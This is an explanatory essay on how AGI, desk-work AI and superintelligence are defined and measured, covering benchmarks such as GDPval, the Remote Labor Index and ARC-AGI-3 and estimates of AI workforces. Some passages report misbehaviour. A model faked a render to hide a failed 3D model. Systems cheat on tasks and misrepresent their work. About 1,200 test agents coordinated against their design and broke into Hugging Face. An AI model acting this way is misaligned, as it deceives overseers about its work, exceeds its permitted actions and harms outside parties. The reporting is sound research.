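# Human-level desk-work AI, physical work and superintelligence: how far apart they are, and whether an intelligence explosion would close the gap quickly

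## What do desk-work AI, AGI and superintelligence mean?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is, roughly, AI whose abilities are as broad as a human being's. Superintelligence is AI that outperforms large, well-organised groups of human experts on virtually all tasks. Desk work is work that a person can do entirely through a computer, such as bookkeeping, programming or drafting a contract, and a desk-work AI is a system that can do such jobs, whether or not it can also control a robot. Forecasters disagree about how far apart these three kinds of AI are, and about whether an intelligence explosion, meaning AI-driven acceleration that compresses years of AI progress into months or less, would close the gap quickly. Some of this disagreement is about facts, but some comes from vocabulary, especially because different authors use "AGI" for quite different machines.

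### What counts as AGI

Mark Gubrud used the term AGI in a 1997 paper, and Shane Legg coined it again in 2001 without knowing of Gubrud's work, as Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues recount in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026). Gubrud meant systems that could be used wherever an operation would otherwise need human intelligence. The book for which Legg proposed the name put more emphasis on learning, requiring an AGI to learn to solve problems it did not know about when it was built.

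Later authors have tried to turn these ideas into standards that a system could pass or fail. OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, defines AGI in its charter as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Position*, a paper from the laboratory Google DeepMind, replaced the single threshold with a series of levels, and they regard "Competent AGI" as the best match for most earlier definitions. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, also from Google DeepMind, adopt that level and describe it as roughly median human ability. Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, use a well-educated adult as the standard. The forecasting site Metaculus needed conditions concrete enough to settle its question *When will the first general AI system be devised*, and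 one of them involves a robot.

A useful test case is a system that does every office job but cannot fix a pipe.

| Standard | What it requires | Does the office-only system pass? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's charter | Outperforming humans at most economically valuable work | Unclear; it depends on how much valuable work is desk work |
| Morris and colleagues, Competent AGI | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults on most non-physical tasks, including learning new skills | Yes, provided it can learn new skills |
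| Genewein and colleagues | Roughly median human level on most cognitive tasks | Yes |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | A well-educated adult's level in ten mental abilities | The pipe is irrelevant, but it could fail on an ability that office jobs do not need |
| Metaculus | Several tests, including robotic assembly of a model car | No |

It is hardest to say whether an office-only system would meet the charter's definition. Baum and Villasenor (2023), in *How close are we to AI that surpasses human intelligence?*, looked at the ten most common jobs in the United States listed by the job site Indeed in March 2023, among them cashier, janitor, bartender, construction worker and bookkeeper. Most of the ten need more manual dexterity than the robots of the time had, and bookkeeping is the only one that a person could plausibly do entirely at a computer. An office-only system therefore falls well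 short by a count of common jobs, but the charter refers to economic value, and the list does not show how much of that value comes from desk work. Morris and colleagues doubt that OpenAI meant to include robotics, because the company closed its robotics research division in 2021. That is weak evidence, since a company may drop a line of research for reasons unrelated to its definitions. Altman (2026), OpenAI's chief executive, restates the mission of making AGI benefit humanity in *Our principles* but does not define AGI there.

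OpenAI's charter also requires a system to outperform people, while most other definitions require only that it match them. Morris and colleagues therefore place OpenAI's threshold near their "Exceptional" level, the 99th percentile of skilled adults. An AI that did every office job about as well as the typical employee would fall short of that threshold even if physical work were excluded.

Their other levels run from Emerging (equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person) through Competent (50th percentile) and Expert (90th) to Superhuman (better than everyone). They deliberately leave out physical tasks. They think physical ability makes a system more general but should not be a precondition for AGI. They allow, however, that a system may need a body to acquire some of its knowledge of the world. They do require metacognition, which includes abilities such as learning a new task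 or recognising when to ask for help.

Morris and colleagues compare a system with adults who already have the relevant skill, so its bookkeeping must match the median bookkeeper's. Genewein and colleagues cite the same level but also refer to the median performance of today's humans, and the median human cannot keep a company's books. Taken literally, this second standard could be met by an AI whose accounting was of no use to an accounting firm. An AI that could do every office job would therefore well exceed that standard in skills such as accounting.

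A minority of standards for AGI require a body. Metaculus asks for a system that can assemble a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari 312 T4, given suitable actuators and written instructions. One demonstration is enough, which is a much weaker requirement than being able to do a plumber's job. The psychologist and AI critic Gary Marcus has proposed that an AGI should be able to work as a competent cook in an arbitrary kitchen, a variant of Steve Wozniak's test of making coffee in one. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) objects to definitions limited to cognitive tasks because a general ability ought to include things like locomotion. The line between mind and body is also not perfectly clear. Burnell and colleagues list ten cognitive faculties on which to compare AI with people, and one of them, the generation of outputs, includes the control of a body or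 robotic actuators.

From here on, AGI means AI that does most cognitive tasks about as well as the median person, whether or not it can do physical work. A physically capable AGI can also do human physical jobs by controlling robots or other machines.

### The bar for superintelligence

The highest level on Morris and colleagues' scale is a system that outperforms every individual human at a wide range of tasks. Genewein and colleagues set the bar higher. They compare superintelligence with large groups of people, because a single AI may run as millions of copies at once, which makes it hard to say whether it is an individual or a crowd. At a minimum, the group they have in mind is tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts, about the size of a whole research field or a large corporation, working on one problem for ten years. A superintelligence would reliably beat that group in, say,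 a tenth of the time or less, and would do so on virtually all tasks that people care about. This excludes systems that are superhuman in a single field, such as AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins.

The imaginary experts have only the technology of 2010, which keeps the standard fixed. People become more capable as their tools improve, so a standard based on human ability would otherwise keep rising. In the extreme case, experts with newer technology could spend their ten years building a superintelligence and then give it the problem.

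There is a lot of room between median human ability and this bar. Genewein and colleagues note that a system at expert level in every field, and above it in none, would belong somewhere in the middle, since no human is an expert in everything. Other authors call that middle region AGI. Keep the Future Human's *What are AGI and superintelligence?* defines "full" AGI as a system at or above top expert level on essentially all cognitive tasks, and superintelligence as whatever goes beyond collective human expertise. One definition of AGI quoted in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) requires all human cognitive skills at a level better than the smartest humans. Two forecasters may therefore agree on every future event and still disagree about the distance from AGI to superintelligence, because one defines AGI as matching the median office worker and the other as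 matching top experts in every field.

### Uneven ability

All of these standards compare a machine with people. The comparison is difficult because a machine's strengths and weaknesses are not balanced as a person's are, an unevenness researchers call "jaggedness". *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) describes how a model may answer one question correctly but give a confident, wrong answer to another that looks much the same. The phrase "jagged frontier" comes from a 2023 field experiment in which Dell'Acqua and colleagues gave AI to management consultants. The AI substantially improved their work on some realistic tasks and made it worse on others that appeared similar.

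Meredith Ringel Morris, Dan Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, propose a way to measure this. For each task they take the model's score *x*, subtract the human average *μ*, and divide by the human standard deviation *σ*, a measure of how widely people's scores spread:

z = (x − μ) / σ

They cap the result, at 3 in either direction in their example, so that one extreme score cannot outweigh the others. Google's model Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 13.20 on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, where the human average was 6.24 and the standard deviation 3.5. That gives z = 1.99, or about the top 3 per cent of expert humans. On the visual puzzles of ARC-AGI-1, the same model scored 41 per cent against a human average of 64.2 and a standard deviation of 22.8, so z = −1.02, or about the bottom 16 per cent. The standard deviation of a model's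 z-values is its jaggedness index, here 1.50. A model with the same z-value on every test would have an index of zero. The successor model, Gemini 3 Pro, was above the human average on both tests, and its index fell to 0.91. Two tests used to illustrate a formula cannot establish a trend, but they show that a model can score below the human average on a test and its successor above it.

Hendrycks and colleagues used a broader profile of ten mental abilities, each worth a tenth of the total score. OpenAI's GPT-5, released in 2025, earned full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, but zero for long-term memory storage, the ability to keep learning new information from recent experience. It scored 57 per cent overall, against 27 per cent for GPT-4, released in 2023. Newer models have since replaced both, but the zero still matters because it shows that a model can excel at mathematics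 without being able to form lasting memories, a combination that would suggest a medical problem in a person.

For this reason, there may be no single moment when AI becomes human-level. Some abilities passed the human median years ago, and others may pass it years from now. We could date human-level AI from when the average ability passes the median or from when the last one does, and those dates could be far apart. Coey (2026) observes in *On Jaggedness* that people who judge AI by its best performances and people who judge it by its worst tend to disagree about its level. Genewein and colleagues expect the first AGI to be superhuman at many tasks already, because it will count as AGI only once its weakest abilities reach human level.

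Stipulating a threshold would fix a date. Burnell and colleagues suggest comparing a system with a representative sample of adults who have finished secondary school, which would make scoring above the median in all ten faculties a definite event. But its date would depend heavily on the sample chosen. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) argues that "human" has no fixed reference point, because people differ so much in schooling, culture and access to tools, and that human competence is an adaptation to a narrow range of tasks. Morris and colleagues decline to say what share of tasks a system must pass to count as general, but they expect it to be very high and probably short of 100 per cent.

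### How developers make current models

Part of the unevenness plausibly comes from how developers build these systems. A language model is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers. Developers first set those numbers through pretraining, in which they give the model a vast quantity of text, most of it written by people, and repeatedly adjust the numbers to improve its predictions of the next fragment of each passage. Learning some mathematics or law helps the model predict the next line of a proof or a legal brief, so it builds up broad knowledge and skill as a by-product.

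The next stage is reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward. In the version that matters most here, developers give the model problems with checkable answers, such as a sum with a known result or code that must pass a set of tests. The model makes many attempts, a program marks them, and training makes the kinds of steps that led to correct answers more likely. This works most directly where answers can be checked easily and reliably. Nobody has a program that can mark a negotiation strategy in the same way. Morris, Altman and colleagues suggest that such training may make a model more jagged by improving it at particular tasks, while more or different pretraining data may make its abilities more even. They offer this as a possibility to investigate and have not measured it.

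Developers can also have the finished model do extra computation when someone uses it, which researchers call test-time computation. The model works through a long chain of intermediate reasoning before answering, or produces several candidate answers and selects one. This improves the current answer but doesn't change the model's adjustable numbers, so the model is no more skilled when it gets the next question.

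That last point marks a difference from a human employee. Burnell and colleagues note that many current systems learn only during training or "in context", that is, from the text in front of them during a particular task. A new clerk who is corrected on Monday does the job slightly better on Tuesday, but a model of this type needs the correction again unless its users save it and include it in later prompts.

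### Claims that need separate evidence

Arguments about the future of AI often start with a system that does office work and end with a machine that can do anything. This inference depends on three claims.

An AI that can do every existing office job may still lack the broad, flexible intelligence of a person. Developers might, for instance, train a system on each of those jobs and end up with one that could not pick up a new job by itself. With people, it is fair to infer general intelligence from job performance, because the abilities that make a good lawyer tend to carry over to other work. *Cognitive Dark Matter* (2026) argues that such intuitions about how performance carries over from task to task go badly wrong with AI, which lacks some of the underlying abilities.

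The usual definitions of AGI leave out physical tasks, so they cannot establish that an AI with a person's general intelligence could soon do a person's physical work. Whether it could depends on robots, data and the physical world.

Human-level AI could lead to superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms whole organisations of people, without doing so quickly. Genewein and colleagues think it unlikely that AI will plateau at or near human intelligence, at least when many systems work together. But they regard the pace beyond that point as very uncertain, because growing computing power and better algorithms speed up progress while diminishing returns to research slow it down.

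One of these claims can be true while the others are false. Suppose AI does every office job and learns new ones unaided, but people still do the plumbing and each improvement in AI takes as long as the one before. The claim about generality would then be true, and the claims about physical ability and speed would be false.

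## How much desk work can AI do, and does that show general intelligence?

AI systems can now produce reports, spreadsheets and presentations that experienced professionals often judge to be as good as a human colleague's. But they still fail at most freelance projects in fields such as animation, architecture and product design. Both findings come from studies in which people compared AI systems' work on samples of paid tasks with work by human professionals.

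### Documents from 44 occupations

GDPval is OpenAI's benchmark, or standard set of test problems, for office work (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025). It covers 44 occupations from the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5 per cent of US gross domestic product. The chosen occupations account for a large share of wages, and at least 60 per cent of their tasks are digital. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own work, such as preparing a price quote for a buyer of medical equipment. A typical task takes an expert about seven hours. Another expert in the same occupation compares the AI's work with a human's, without being told which is which, and picks the better one or declares a tie.

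In the first round of tests the best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, won or tied on 47.6 per cent of tasks. By February 2026 OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro had reached 74 per cent (Brand and Burnham, 2026, *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*). The grading is noisy, since two experts who judged the same pair of documents agreed only 71 per cent of the time.

The newest GDPval scores, in Artificial Analysis's *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark*, compare AI models with one another rather than with people. They use Elo ratings, the system used to rank chess players. In late November 2026 Claude Opus 5.5 led with 1866, too close to Meta's Muse Wonder Full (1857) and Kimi K3.1 Pro (1856) for the order to mean much. A version of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash is fixed at 1600, so by the usual Elo formula Opus 5.5 would win about 82 per cent of comparisons with it. This shows that models have continued to improve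 since DeepSeek's, but not how often Opus 5.5 would beat a human expert.

A high win rate also saves less time than one might expect. Patwardhan and colleagues considered a professional who asks a model to do a task, checks the result, and does the task unaided if the result is not good enough. The expected time is

T = M + R + (1 − w)H

where M is the model's working time, R is the time needed to review its work, H is the time the professional would need alone, and w is the model's win rate. GPT-5 worked about 90 times as fast as the experts. But H averaged 404 minutes, R averaged 109 minutes and w was 39 per cent, so T comes to about 360 minutes, and the professional works only 1.12 times as fast as before. With the older GPT-4o, which won 12.5 per cent of the time, the professional would have been slower than without any AI.

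Most of the remaining time would go to checking. On the same figures, even a model that never failed would make the professional only about 3.6 times as fast if each result still took 109 minutes to review. Patwardhan and colleagues expect review to get quicker with practice, and they left out the time people already spend checking each other's work. Still, the calculation shows why employers care how far they can trust a model as well as how often it succeeds.

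### Whole freelance projects

Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) built the *Remote Labor Index* from 240 projects that clients had already paid freelancers to do. They bought the projects, mostly from freelancers on the website Upwork. Each project consists of the client's brief, the files the freelancer received, and the finished work. The projects took people 28.9 hours on average, though half took 11.5 hours or less. One asks for a 3D model of a set of earbuds with five product animations, and another for an arrangement of a song for specified instruments.

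Human evaluators compare the AI's work with the freelancer's. They count a project as automated if the AI's version is at least as good and a reasonable client would accept it as the commissioned work. The best system in the original study, an AI agent called Manus, automated 2.5 per cent of projects. Evaluators complained of childlike drawings, missing files and videos that stopped too early. Scale Labs, in *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, classed 45.6 per cent of the failures as poor quality and 35.7 per cent as incomplete. Some projects failed in more than one way.

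Scores have since risen quickly. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports 6.3 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, 8.3 per cent for Anthropic's Opus 4.8 and 15.8 per cent for Anthropic's Fable 5. In July, the newsletter Import AI (2026) gave the top score as 16.1 per cent, but the Center for AI Safety and Scale Labs, which run the benchmark together, both list 15.8.

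Some of this rise probably comes from giving the AI more time and better tools. In the first tests, the AI had one hour per project and little of the relevant software. The newer systems had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional applications, and a second AI that criticised drafts until it approved them or the budget ran out. The Center for AI Safety did not test the older models under these conditions, so it is unclear how much of the improvement comes from the models themselves. The newer results still show what AI can do with good equipment.

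### Why the two tests disagree

In February 2026 the best AI scores were 74 per cent on GDPval and 4 per cent on the Remote Labor Index. Brand and Burnham attribute the difference partly to the length of the projects and partly to the kind of product required. GDPval tasks mostly involve research and writing, and they end in text or ordinary office files. The freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index mostly end in visual or audio work, which AI is generally worse at producing than text.

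Length seems the weaker explanation. When the Center for AI Safety sorted the freelance projects by length, models did no worse on the longer ones. Current systems couldn't do some work that a professional finishes quickly, such as transcribing music or trying out a video game, but they took only minutes on some digital art and coding projects that would have taken a person hours. GDPval does show an effect of length. Its win rates are highest for tasks that take people under two hours and fall steadily as tasks get longer, which would suggest poor results on 29-hour projects.

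A third benchmark, APEX-Agents, also suggests that length alone does not determine how well AI does a task. Its tasks, drawn from the work of investment-banking analysts, management consultants and corporate lawyers, take people only about two hours on average. Brand and Burnham put the best score as of February 2026 at 30 per cent, far below the score on the longer GDPval tasks. The comparison is rough, because APEX-Agents uses an AI grader and tasks that were revised to make them harder for AI. Its folders also contain irrelevant documents and half-finished projects, as a real office's might.

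The choice of projects also affects the scores. Mazeika and colleagues needed work that evaluators could inspect in a web browser, so they excluded back-end programming, the part of a website that users don't see. Coding is one of the things current AI does best, so this exclusion probably lowers the score. GDPval, by contrast, includes a lot of writing and research, which language models do well. Both tests leave out work that consists of dealing with other people.

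The two scores therefore describe different parts of desk work, and we can't average them to find the share of all desk work AI can do. Measuring that share would require a sample in which each kind of work appears as often as it does in the economy. OpenAI computed its GDPval results on the 220 published tasks, which cover 208 of the 1,470 tasks it counted in O*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of occupations. The Remote Labor Index covers 23 of Upwork's 64 categories.

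Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026), in *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, collected a larger sample for text tasks alone, with over 60,000 evaluations by experienced workers of AI's performance on more than 6,000 tasks derived from O*NET. They found that AI improves gradually across many tasks at once, with little sign of sudden jumps in a few areas. They included only text tasks that a language model could plausibly address, so their result cannot be extended to the visual projects on which AI still does badly.

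### Reliability over long work

The organisation METR measures an AI model by its time horizon, which is the length of task it can complete at a given success rate. Task length is the time a skilled human would need to do the work. METR tests the model on tasks of many lengths, mostly in software, and fits a curve showing how its success rate falls as tasks get longer. The 50 per cent horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts success half the time. The 80 per cent horizon is shorter because the model has to succeed more often.

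METR regards time horizons above 16 hours as unreliable with its current tasks. Estimating the task length at which a model fails half the time requires plenty of tasks that it fails, and a strong model completes most of those available. The estimate then depends on a handful of very long tasks and on the assumed shape of the curve. A very high measured horizon may therefore be real, but the test cannot show whether the true value is much higher or somewhat lower. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) reports more loosely that, in AI research, the best systems complete tasks that take experts hours to days, whereas in 2023 they could complete only tasks that took seconds.

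Succeeding half the time is not reliable enough for most employers. Suppose a model is equally likely to fail in each hour of work and has a 50 per cent horizon of ten hours. Its chance of completing a task that takes a person *t* hours is then 0.5 raised to the power *t*/10. Its 80 per cent horizon is about 3.2 hours, and the longest task that it completes 99 per cent of the time takes a person less than nine minutes. Real systems may do better than this on long tasks if they detect and correct their own mistakes, or worse if early mistakes cause later ones. Even so, someone who gives a day's work to a model with a ten-hour horizon would still need to check it.

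Time horizons also depend on the assumption that tasks that take people longer are harder for AI. The Center for AI Safety thinks this is true in fields such as coding, but it declines to calculate a time horizon for its freelance projects because AI's success rate does not fall on the longer ones. A horizon measured on software tasks is therefore a poor guide to the length of project a model could complete in, say, animation.

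How a system fails also matters. Patwardhan and colleagues asked other experts to look at tasks on which GPT-5 had lost to a human. Most often they called its work acceptable but weaker than the human's. About 29 per cent of the ratings were "bad" or "catastrophic", including about 3 per cent that were catastrophic, such as for giving a wrong diagnosis or recommending fraud. The time formula above leaves out such failures, though even a rare one could outweigh all the time the model had saved.

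Some failures are easy to fix. More than half of the PDF files that GPT-5 produced contained stray black squares. Patwardhan and colleagues got rid of these by giving the model general instructions, such as to avoid unusual characters and to convert its documents into images and look at them. The instructions also raised its win rate by five percentage points. Other failures are harder to catch because the AI conceals them. In one freelance project, the client wanted a 3D model of a redesigned bathroom and realistic pictures of it. GPT-5.5 built a crude, shapeless model, then used an image generator to make an attractive picture that was not based on the model. Chan and colleagues also report that current systems sometimes cheat on tasks and misrepresent what they have done.

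Having a second AI check the work does not yet solve this problem. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge and adjusted it until its results matched human evaluations of older models. It then accepted far too many projects from newer models, including 17.9 per cent of GPT-5.5's, when human evaluators accepted 6.25 per cent. It still ranked the models in nearly the right order. AI judges may therefore be good enough to rank models, yet misleading about how much professional work those models can do.

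Even work that passes checks written in advance can be unsuitable. Whitfill and colleagues pointed out in March 2026 that AI-written code may pass a project's automated tests even though the project's maintainers would not merge it (accept it into the shared program). Code can work and still be hard to read or to change later. Training could even widen the gap between passing tests and satisfying maintainers, because developers train models on code that has to pass tests. Artificial Analysis now runs FrontierCode-AA 2.0, a benchmark of 132 coding tasks in which a change succeeds only if a maintainer would merge it.

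### From tasks to jobs

An AI that scored 100 per cent on all of these tests might still be unable to do anyone's whole job, because in the tests it gets a complete brief, works alone and hands in the result. An employee has to find out what the client wants, ask a colleague why last year's figures look odd, and revise the work when the manager changes the plan. Patwardhan and colleagues explicitly left out tasks that need conversation or a company's own software, and tasks that depend on extensive tacit knowledge, meaning things that workers know but nobody has written down.

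They did try once to measure how much context matters. They shortened the instructions to 42 per cent of their original length by removing hints such as where to find a figure in the files and what format the client expected. GPT-5 did worse, mainly because it struggled to work out the missing context. A human newcomer might also have done worse, and the experiment didn't test this. But an experienced employee would already know much of what the researchers removed.

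Companies could supply some of this context by writing more of it down, but learning on the job is harder to replace. Every task in GDPval and the Remote Labor Index stands alone, so a system that makes the same mistake 50 times scores no worse than one that makes 50 different mistakes. An employer would train a worker who made different mistakes but dismiss one who kept repeating the same mistake. These benchmarks can't show whether an AI would get better at a particular job over its first year, which is a large part of what employers expect from a person.

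Brand and Burnham conclude that AI with very high scores would change how professionals work without replacing them. People would spend less time producing documents and more time planning, delegating and checking, as many programmers already do. This is plausible if the AI can do only isolated tasks, but less so if it also learns to plan and check reliably, because it could then do the tasks left to people.

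Measuring AI against "what people are paid to do" is also difficult because AI changes what people are paid to do. For example, a company might hire freelancers to translate product descriptions, retouch photographs and negotiate with suppliers. Once a chatbot can do the first two jobs, the company stops advertising them. A researcher who then looked at the company's advertisements would find that AI can do none of the advertised work, even though it can do two of the three jobs the company used to pay for.

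This selection effect weakens the common sceptical argument that AI must have made little progress if companies still hire people for remote work, because the work they still hire people for is disproportionately work that AI can't do. The effect is also a problem for optimists. An AI that could do every office job of 2022 might be unable to do many office jobs of 2030, if by then those jobs consist mostly of what earlier systems couldn't do. Import AI frames the economic question similarly, as whether AI's abilities expand faster than the range of work in which people keep a comparative advantage.

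The effect is stronger the more slowly AI takes over office work. If AI went from doing a tenth of office work to nearly all of it within a year, companies would have little time to reorganise, and the list of jobs would hardly change before AI could do them. If the change took 20 years, there might never be a recognisable moment at which AI could do "every office job", even if it did far more than today's office workers do. Projects in a fixed collection such as the Remote Labor Index don't disappear when AI learns to do them, so the collection can track progress on that past work, though not on whatever people will be doing by then.

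### Learning an unfamiliar game

A sceptic could accept all the office results and still deny that they show general intelligence. A language model's training data contains many reports, contracts and spreadsheets, so the model may be good at office work because it has seen so much of it. Answering this objection requires a task that the model could not have practised.

The ARC Prize Foundation built ARC-AGI-3, a collection of turn-based games made by human designers, for this purpose. It gives players no instructions, rules or stated goals (ARC Prize, *Announcing ARC-AGI-3*, 2026). A player has to press buttons, see what happens, guess what counts as winning and then plan how to do it. People can solve all of the games. The score also depends on how many actions a player needs, so an AI cannot do well just by trying everything.

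Success depends partly on the harness, the software that passes information to the model during a test and carries out its chosen actions. With the Standard harness, the model keeps only the notes it writes for itself. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next and compresses long histories so the model can keep using them.

| Model | Harness | Score |
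|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 (best at launch, March 2026) | Standard | 0.50% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Standard | 7.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) | Standard | 30.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI's own settings | 38.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | Standard | 62.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | Provider Adapter | 99.9% |

The launch score comes from Buntz's *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark, near-perfect with custom adapter* (2026), and the Opus 5 result comes from ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026). The two figures for GPT-5.6 Sol come from two articles in The Decoder, *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* and *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. OpenAI reported the 38.3 per cent itself, using preserved reasoning and compression much like those in the Provider Adapter harness.

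The rise is strong evidence against the claim that systems of this kind cannot learn anything that was absent from their training. In March, people solved every game while the best AI scored half a per cent. Six months later, ARC Prize reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that Astra with the Provider Adapter had needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 per cent of levels. That baseline is the median among those who completed the level, from a group of about 500 members of the public. ARC Prize had expected AI to go on needing more actions than people, and acknowledges that it was wrong.

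Sceptics can still make the more limited argument that Astra may have had a good deal of practice at this type of puzzle, even if each scored game was new to it. Developers can study the public games and train models on similar ones. The scores don't show whether Astra's results came from such practice or from a general ability to learn. Either way, Astra had to discover the rules of each game during play. ARC Prize saw it invent a compact notation to keep track of objects, rules and plans.

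With the Standard harness, Astra scored between 17.5 and 62.7 per cent, depending heavily on how much reasoning its users allowed. With the Provider Adapter, which preserved its earlier thoughts, it reached 99.9 per cent and never scored below 96.7 per cent, even with no extended reasoning. This suggests that many of its failures with the Standard harness came from losing track of what it had already worked out, since it could infer the rules of nearly every game when its earlier thoughts were kept.

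In this respect the Provider Adapter is closer to the conditions of the human players, who could remember what they had been thinking a minute earlier. The advantage of the Standard harness is that it tests every company's model under the same conditions. ARC Prize also believes that a future AGI should be able to succeed with it, deciding for itself what to write down. An employer buying an AI system would have little reason to care about this, because it would be buying the model together with its memory software. In *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI cites the 99.9 per cent and treats the benchmark as saturated, meaning there is almost no room left to improve.

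ARC Prize still does not claim that Astra is AGI. It defines AGI as a system that can acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. When it launched the benchmark, it warned that a perfect score would not prove that a system is AGI. The benchmark's games follow fixed rules, respond to the same action the same way every time, and have a definite end. Real work often has none of these features. A salesperson can repeat a successful pitch to a second customer and lose the sale, and a manager may never learn whether a decision was right.

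A test can require the same abilities as a job but much less of them. ARC Prize therefore hasn't necessarily changed its standard, as a critic might claim, even though *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* described novelty, ambiguity, planning and adaptation as the same demands that real-world tasks make. ARC Prize's human players attempted about nine games in a 90-minute session, or roughly one every ten minutes. Astra has therefore shown that it can learn something new that takes a person about ten minutes to learn, while a new employee may spend months learning a job.

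## Would AI at the level of one office worker amount to superintelligence?

Suppose a future system could learn an office job over several months, as a new employee does, and then do it about as well as the average person in that job. Because it would be software, its owner could start a thousand more copies within hours, run them faster, give them an enormous memory and share what each one learned with all the others. On this argument, human-level AI would be superhuman almost as soon as it existed.

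### Speed, numbers and quality

In his book *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished three forms of superintelligence. A speed superintelligence can do everything a human mind can, but much faster. Bostrom's example is a mind running 10,000 times as fast as a brain, which could write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. A collective superintelligence consists of many lesser minds that together far outperform any existing person or organisation. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and vastly smarter, in roughly the way that people are smarter than chimpanzees.

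Genewein and colleagues list six advantages of digital minds over biological ones, all of which grow with computing power. Most of these advantages make digital minds faster or more numerous.

| Advantage | What it allows | Form of superintelligence it mainly supports |
|---|---|---|
| Fast input and output | Reading several books in seconds | Speed |
| Fast processing | Thinking more quickly, or following many lines of thought at once | Speed |
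| Large memory | Keeping far more in mind than a person can | Quality, perhaps |
| Independence from particular hardware | Moving to a better computer, possibly while running | Speed |
| Exact copying | Duplicating a worker together with everything it has learned | Collective |
| Sharing of experience | Training every copy on what each one has done | Collective |

Only memory directly affects quality, and more of it may help less than expected. Neil Lawrence, a computer scientist whose argument Genewein and colleagues discuss, thinks people form deep, general ideas partly because they take in and pass on information so slowly. A machine without that limit may need such ideas less and never develop them. Models seem to learn many human ideas from training on human writing, but it is unclear whether this fully solves the problem.

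Human teams are often delayed while everyone waits for the one person who understands some part of the project. A team of AIs could avoid this by making exact copies of that member, as Second Thoughts' *Intermediate Superintelligence* points out. The essay suggests that such advantages, along with not getting tired or ill, might make AI several times as productive as equally intelligent people.

Sharing experience between copies is harder because most current models do not retain what they learn on a task, so one copy's experience does not automatically improve the others. Even a full record of one copy's work may not teach another to make good decisions. For example, the record might show a negotiator accepting a low offer but leave out the private information that made the offer worth taking, and a copy trained on it could learn to accept low offers even when they are not worth taking.

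### How many copies could one company run?

Chan and colleagues estimate the size of the workforce that a single company could run if it had AI as good at AI research as human experts. Models read and write text in short fragments called tokens. OpenAI has enough computing power to generate about 10¹³ tokens a day. On a benchmark of AI research tasks, models wrote an average of 5 × 10⁵ tokens in runs of up to eight hours, which Chan and colleagues treat as one researcher's working day. Dividing the first number by the second gives

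10¹³ / (5 × 10⁵) = 2 × 10⁷

or about 20 million researchers. The number of tokens in a researcher's day could be ten times higher or lower, so the range is from 2 million to 200 million. Leading AI companies currently employ thousands of researchers.

The main assumption is that an expert-level AI would need no more computing power to run than today's systems. It might need much more, since better models may be larger or have to think for longer. If a day of expert work took a thousand times as much computing power, the 20 million researchers would shrink to 20,000. But this might only delay the larger workforce. Genewein and colleagues conservatively estimate that the computing power needed to run a fixed AI workload falls at least fourfold a year, and at that rate a thousandfold difference would disappear in about five years. The estimate of 20 million also assumes that the company devotes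 all of its capacity for running models to these researchers, leaving none for its customers.

The standard for superintelligence was to outperform tens of thousands of experts working on one problem for ten years. If there are 50,000 experts, they do 500,000 years of work. Twenty million AI researchers would do the same amount in about nine days, and 2 million would need three months. Expert-level AI would easily meet that standard if only the amount of work mattered.

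An AI at the level of an average office worker is further from superintelligence. The same computing power might run the equivalent of 20 million average bookkeepers, but together they could not design a jet engine. Some of them might become good at engineering if they studied it, but that would depend on how well they learn, which the number of workers doesn't measure.

### Why a crowd of copies might disappoint

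Copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose each copy has a 60 per cent chance of answering a yes-or-no question correctly. If their mistakes are independent, a majority vote among 101 copies will be right about 98 per cent of the time. If they all make the same mistakes, the vote will be right only 60 per cent of the time, no better than a single copy. The accuracy of a vote among real copies would fall somewhere in between, because a model's answers vary with chance and with the documents it has read.

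Human organisations gain from working in parallel and from having specialists who know different things. According to Genewein and colleagues, groups of current AI systems mostly gain only from working in parallel. Their "specialists" are often the same general model with different instructions, and it is an open question how much such a group can add to the intelligence of its members. Developers could instead train a separate model for each specialism and copy each one, which should make shared mistakes less common.

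A large group must also coordinate. Ten workers form 45 pairs who might need to talk to each other, while 20 million form about 200 trillion. Human organisations handle this with layers of managers, but information gets lost between the layers. AI groups may need fewer layers, because an AI chief executive could talk to practically every employee. But talking uses computing power that could go to other work, so a group with a fixed amount of computing power would eventually get less done as it added workers.

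AI systems can already coordinate in fairly large groups. Chan and colleagues describe an incident in which OpenAI tested the hacking ability of roughly 1,200 AI agents that were meant to work separately. The agents instead coordinated through a makeshift message board and broke into the AI company Hugging Face. This is evidence that hundreds of copies can organise themselves without a manager, though in this case they organised to do something OpenAI did not want.

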